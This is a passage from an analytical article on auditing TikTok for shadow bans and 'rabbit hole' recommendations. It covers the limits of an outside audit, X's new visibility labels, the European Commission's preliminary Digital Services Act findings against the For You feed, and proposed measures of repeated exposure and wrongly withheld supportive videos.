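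Pro-Palestine accounts posted mostly in Arabic, and pro-Israel accounts almost never did. A difference in views could therefore reflect the size and habits of each language's audience. Among English-language videos, pro-Palestine accounts had slightly greater reach, but the difference was not significant.

### What the null result rules out

Ibrahim and Girmay's evidence does not rule out a large gap in reach, although they conclude that there was no moderate or large gap in their sample. The interval for Trump extends to a δ of 0.49, at which pro-Trump accounts would have greater reach in about three-quarters of pairs, and most people would consider that a large gap. If the true δ were 0.5, the test would miss it about a third of the time.

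The study's model of individual videos adjusts for followers and video age. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it estimates that videos from the pro-Trump side got 2.3 times as many views as those from the anti-Trump side (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6). For the pro-Israel side, the estimate is 1.6 times (0.45 to 5.4). Neither difference is statistically significant, but a several-fold gap remains possible. The study makes an extreme gap unlikely and shows that the pooled result is not evidence of one.

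It also compares only opposing sides. If TikTok halved the reach of all political videos, both sides would lose equally and the gap would stay at zero. Detecting this would require comparing political videos with videos on other topics, as in the analysis of the outage.

Demotion of individual posts could also go undetected. Suppose an account's five videos have reach values of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, with a median of 100. If TikTok cut the two weakest to zero, the median would still be 100, and if it cut the two strongest instead, the median would fall only to 80. The median account in the study had five on-topic videos, so TikTok could have demoted several posts with little effect on the result.

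The audit did find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the opposing sides, while comments differed little. The difference remained among English-language videos about Israel and Palestine. It was significant under the planned statistical correction, but only borderline under the strictest one. Ibrahim and Girmay think the accounts with higher engagement had more enthusiastic audiences, which they consider a better explanation than suppression.

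But suppression can also raise engagement per view. Suppose a video gets 1,000 views from followers, 10% of whom like it, and 9,000 from strangers, 2% of whom like it. Overall, 2.8% of views lead to a like. If the platform stopped showing the video to strangers, the rate would rise to 10%.

Equal reach may not be the right baseline either. If TikTok normally gives more reach to videos that people like and save, the more engaging side should have had greater reach, and a penalty could have cancelled out that advantage. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression, and outsiders can't tell from public counts whether it occurred.

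### What a credible audit needs

Ibrahim and Girmay propose a protocol for future audits. With two additions, a clear definition of the restriction and a comparison topic, it has six steps:

1. Define the suspected restriction and choose a test that could detect it. A search test is no use for finding demotion in a feed.
2. Choose the accounts, outcomes and comparisons before looking at the results.
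3. Compare accounts when the claim is about groups of accounts. If the claim is about single posts, use a model that allows for similarities between posts from the same account. In either case, report the design effect and the effective sample size.
4. Compare accounts of similar size, language and region, and videos of the same age.
5. Include posts on topics that the platform has no obvious reason to suppress.
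6. Report how large a gap the study could have missed, and how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

The last step matters because researchers have many such choices. Ibrahim and Girmay tried 24 reasonable combinations of unit, outcome and language, and 19 gave significant results, though not all in the same direction.

An audit also needs enough accounts. Suppose about two-thirds of accounts have a reach within a factor of three of the typical account. Detecting a halving of one side's reach would then require about 43 accounts per side by the usual sample-size formula, and detecting a 20% reduction would require about 420. Ibrahim and Girmay had 12 to 17 per side on their two main topics.

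### What only the platform's records could settle

Even with thousands of accounts, outside auditors would have to guess why a video got few views. The platform's logs could show how many people it offered the video to, how many skipped it, and the video's score before and after any demotion rule. This data could distinguish demotion by a rule from a poor reception by viewers. To measure how much the rule reduced reach, the platform would still need an experiment, such as releasing demoted items at random.

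X has begun to give authors some of this information. In August 2026, it launched a page called Under the Hood, which at first offered mostly aggregate statistics in raw data files, according to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026). Hutchinson's *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (2026) reports that X later added the countries where it had withheld a user's posts because of a legal demand. By November, users could see which posts had labels that limited their visibility, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

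Such tools don't always satisfy the people they are meant for. Instagram has had one since 2023, and creators quoted in LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) called it "performative transparency".

X's labels could still help researchers. If volunteers shared their reports, researchers could check whether outside tests detect restrictions that X has confirmed, and compare labelled and unlabelled posts from the same account. But volunteers who suspect a shadow ban would probably be overrepresented, and a label doesn't show how many views a post would have had without the restriction.

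## What platforms report and what the European Commission asks for

Outside researchers see only what a platform makes public, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to examine their own recommender systems and report what they find. TikTok has been on the list of these platforms since 25 April 2023, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) puts its number of users in the EU at 169 million.

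### The duties in Articles 34 and 35

Under Article 34, a platform must assess four kinds of risk every year: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to public health and minors, which includes mental wellbeing. It must also consider whether and how its recommender's design influences these risks. A count of rule-breaking videos doesn't measure that influence, because it can't show whether 100 recommendations of dieting videos went to 100 different people or all to the same person.

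Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have identified. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) explains that the options include changing the recommender, the default settings or the rules. Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 specifies how to measure effectiveness.

### The findings on the For You feed

On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches both articles. According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said users "cannot easily escape" these rabbit holes.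 The Commission therefore alleges saturation and entrapment, but it doesn't claim in the announcement that the videos become more severe.

It alleges that TikTok failed to assess this risk adequately or reduce it effectively. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release on why TikTok's measures fall short. Its efforts to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice.

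Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators examined about 20,000 videos and consulted mental health professionals and system design specialists. They deliberately focused on legal videos that TikTok's rules allow, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Officials argue that one such video may be harmless but hundreds can damage someone's wellbeing. If they are right, deleting more videos won't solve the problem.

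Outsiders can't yet check how common such sequences are, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. There is also little evidence on whether repeated body-image content causes harm. But TikTok could have failed to assess the risk properly even if nobody has proved how much harm the content causes.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would probably change the feed most. In the audit by Jamie and colleagues, watching for longer was enough to raise an account's share of mental health videos. But likes could drive a similar feedback loop, and a teenager with an eating disorder might explicitly ask for dieting videos.

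TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

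Past fines have been much lower, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*. The Commission says it wants a solution rather than a penalty. The proceedings have no fixed deadline, and the Commission had not announced a final decision by early December 2026. Its proposed KIDS Act would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

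### TikTok's 2025 risk assessment

TikTok had already identified much of this risk in its own 2025 assessment, under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok acknowledges that recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even when every video follows the rules. The assessment's weakness is how it measures the risk.

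TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", which uses models to avoid showing a series of similar videos on certain permitted themes, including borderline extreme dieting and fitness, and mental health narratives. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". That description would still be accurate if TikTok raised its limit from, say, three similar videos to ten.

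TikTok also doesn't rate this risk separately. It rates a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and it doesn't separate minors from adults. It rates the overall risk as "Medium-High" before countermeasures and "Medium" after them. If better screen-time tools reduced extended use while repeated exposure got worse, the combined rating could still improve.

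The evidence for the "Medium" rating includes removals of rule-breaking videos. Between July 2024 and March 2025, after user reports, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. As Isola points out, removals can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

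TikTok reports how many people use its controls, but not how well the controls work. By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered hashtags or keywords, about 1.6% of the 169 million users it reported that August. If filtering halved unwanted videos for those people, and they had previously seen as many as everyone else, total exposure to unwanted videos would fall by only 0.8%. According to Chapman and Steinberg, documents from US lawsuits show similarly low adoption among minors, with often fewer than 2% using Meta's and TikTok's main safety tools.

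The same documents show that TikTok can measure outcomes. It tracked screen time by age group and percentile, and found that the top 10% of users aged 13 to 17 by screen time spent more than four hours a day on the app. It classed six hours or more, the 99th percentile, as "objective harmful usage". It also ran randomised tests of its screen-time tools, and managers would accept a tool only if it cut time on the app by no more than about 5%. For a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on TikTok, that is about 12 minutes. The documents come mainly from the plaintiffs' side and some are several years old, but TikTok could apply the same methods to repeated content.

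Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death doesn't show whether the changes would have protected him, but it makes the ethical problem with such control groups very clear.

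A control group that large also seems hard to justify. On a platform with 100 million users, 10% is 10 million people, about 16 times as many as a trial needs in each group to detect an average effect of 0.005 standard deviations.

### What an outcome measure would need

Isola argues that a measure against rabbit holes is effective if it reduces how often, and for how long, users get successive recommendations that are harmful because of their repetition. Turning this into a number requires several decisions. The figures in the table are only examples:

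| Decision | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theme list | Weight-loss tips, fasting and "what I eat in a day" count as one theme | A platform can split a theme into three and stay within the limit for each |
| Window | 50 consecutive videos | 20 dieting videos are only 5% of a day's 400, but 40% of a window of 50 if they come close together |
| Tolerated repeats | Five per window | Nobody can say when repetition becomes a failure |
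| Run length | Number of videos during which the feed stays over the limit | A bad ten minutes counts the same as a bad week |
| Exit time | Number of videos between pressing "not interested" and getting back under the limit | A button that does nothing counts as a safeguard |
| Separate results for minors | Ages 13–15, 16–17 and adults | Results for adults can hide a problem among teenagers |

A rule against showing two similar videos in a row would be too weak, because a feed that alternated between dieting and dance videos would satisfy it and still show 25 dieting videos in every 50.

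Commission officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. A platform that measures exit time should therefore also check whether the feed is still under the limit several hundred videos later. It should also measure exit time for people who only skip the videos, since many users will never find the button.

### A better average and a worse extreme

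Suppose 100,000 teenagers each see 200 videos a day, and a platform introduces a new spacing model to reduce repeated dieting videos:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dieting share for 99% of the teenagers | 4% | 3% |
| Dieting share for the most exposed 1% | 40% | 60% |
| Average dieting share | 4.36% | 3.57% |
| Daily dieting videos for each of the most exposed 1% | 80 | 120 |

The platform could truthfully report that average exposure had fallen by 18%, even though the 1,000 most exposed teenagers, whom the measure should help most, would each see 40 more dieting videos a day. This could happen if spacing worked best for people with many interests, because the system would have plenty of other videos to put between the dieting ones.

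Platforms should therefore report the 99th percentile as well as the average. Tracking the most exposed users over time can overstate the spacing model's effect. If a platform picked the top 1% in January and measured them again in March, their exposure would probably have fallen even if the model did nothing, because January was an unusual peak for some of them. Comparing the 99th percentiles of two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

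### Supportive videos that spacing withholds

A model that spaces out mental health videos will also withhold some that help people. Platforms don't issue statements of reasons for these omissions, but the omissions still matter under the Digital Services Act. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) points to Article 35(3), which refers to the fundamental rights of "all parties involved". These parties include people looking for support and the people who make the videos.

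A report on such a measure would therefore need two rates:

harmful-exposure rate = harmful videos shown ÷ all videos shown

wrongful-omission rate = supportive videos withheld ÷ supportive videos the feed would otherwise have shown

Suppose that without any spacing, a user's next 50 videos would include 20 about mental health, eight of them harmful and 12 supportive. The platform could limit the theme to five videos, chosen at random, or use a classifier that withholds 75% of the harmful videos and mistakenly withholds 25% of the supportive ones:

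| | Harmful videos shown | Supportive videos shown | Harmful-exposure rate | Wrongful-omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 8 | 12 | 16% | 0% |
| Limit of five | 2 | 3 | 4% | 75% |
| Classifier | 2 | 9 | 4% | 25% |

The limit and the classifier reduce harmful exposure equally, but the limit withholds three times as many supportive videos. A regulator who counted only repeats would still prefer the limit, because the classifier lets through 11 videos on the theme.

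The Commission might still be right. It argues that videos can be harmless individually but damaging in bulk. If so, no classifier that judges each video separately can sort them properly. Eleven videos about loneliness could make someone feel worse even if nine of them are kind. A viewer may also get less from a twelfth breathing exercise than from the football clip that replaces it.

The platform could estimate the wrongful-omission rate by logging each feed before and after the spacing step and having reviewers label random samples of both the kept and the removed videos.

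### Should there be a fixed limit?

The Commission says that TikTok's measures don't "sufficiently" reduce repetition, while TikTok sets its own risk tolerance and can change it. With a fixed, published limit, such as five videos per theme in any 50, TikTok would know what it had to achieve and couldn't redefine success after seeing the results. Researchers could check whether TikTok had met the limit, and regulators could compare it with Instagram or YouTube by the same standard.

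But a platform could treat the limit as a target. If it showed five dieting videos in every 50, someone who watches 400 videos a day would see 40 dieting videos without the platform breaching the limit. The Commission keeps its tests secret for a similar reason. Researchers also don't know how many dieting videos it takes to harm a teenager, and the number is probably lower for one recovering from an eating disorder.

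Labelling errors are another problem. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 8% of videos unrelated to a theme, which is roughly the lower estimate for the mental health audit. If the errors are independent, about 21% of windows with no videos on that theme would appear to break the limit of five. A platform could be penalised for its classifier's mistakes, or could reduce its recorded breaches by choosing a classifier that misses more relevant videos.

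There is therefore a stronger case for standardizing the method than for setting a binding limit. The Commission could require every large platform to use the same themes and windows, to report results for its most exposed users and for minors, and to publish both error rates. It could use a provisional limit to decide which feeds to investigate, without treating every breach as a violation, and keep its own test accounts secret. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* argues that the European Board should examine platforms' assessments critically and draw on work by academics and civil society groups. Comparable figures would help the Board do this, and would eventually provide some evidence for where to set a binding limit.
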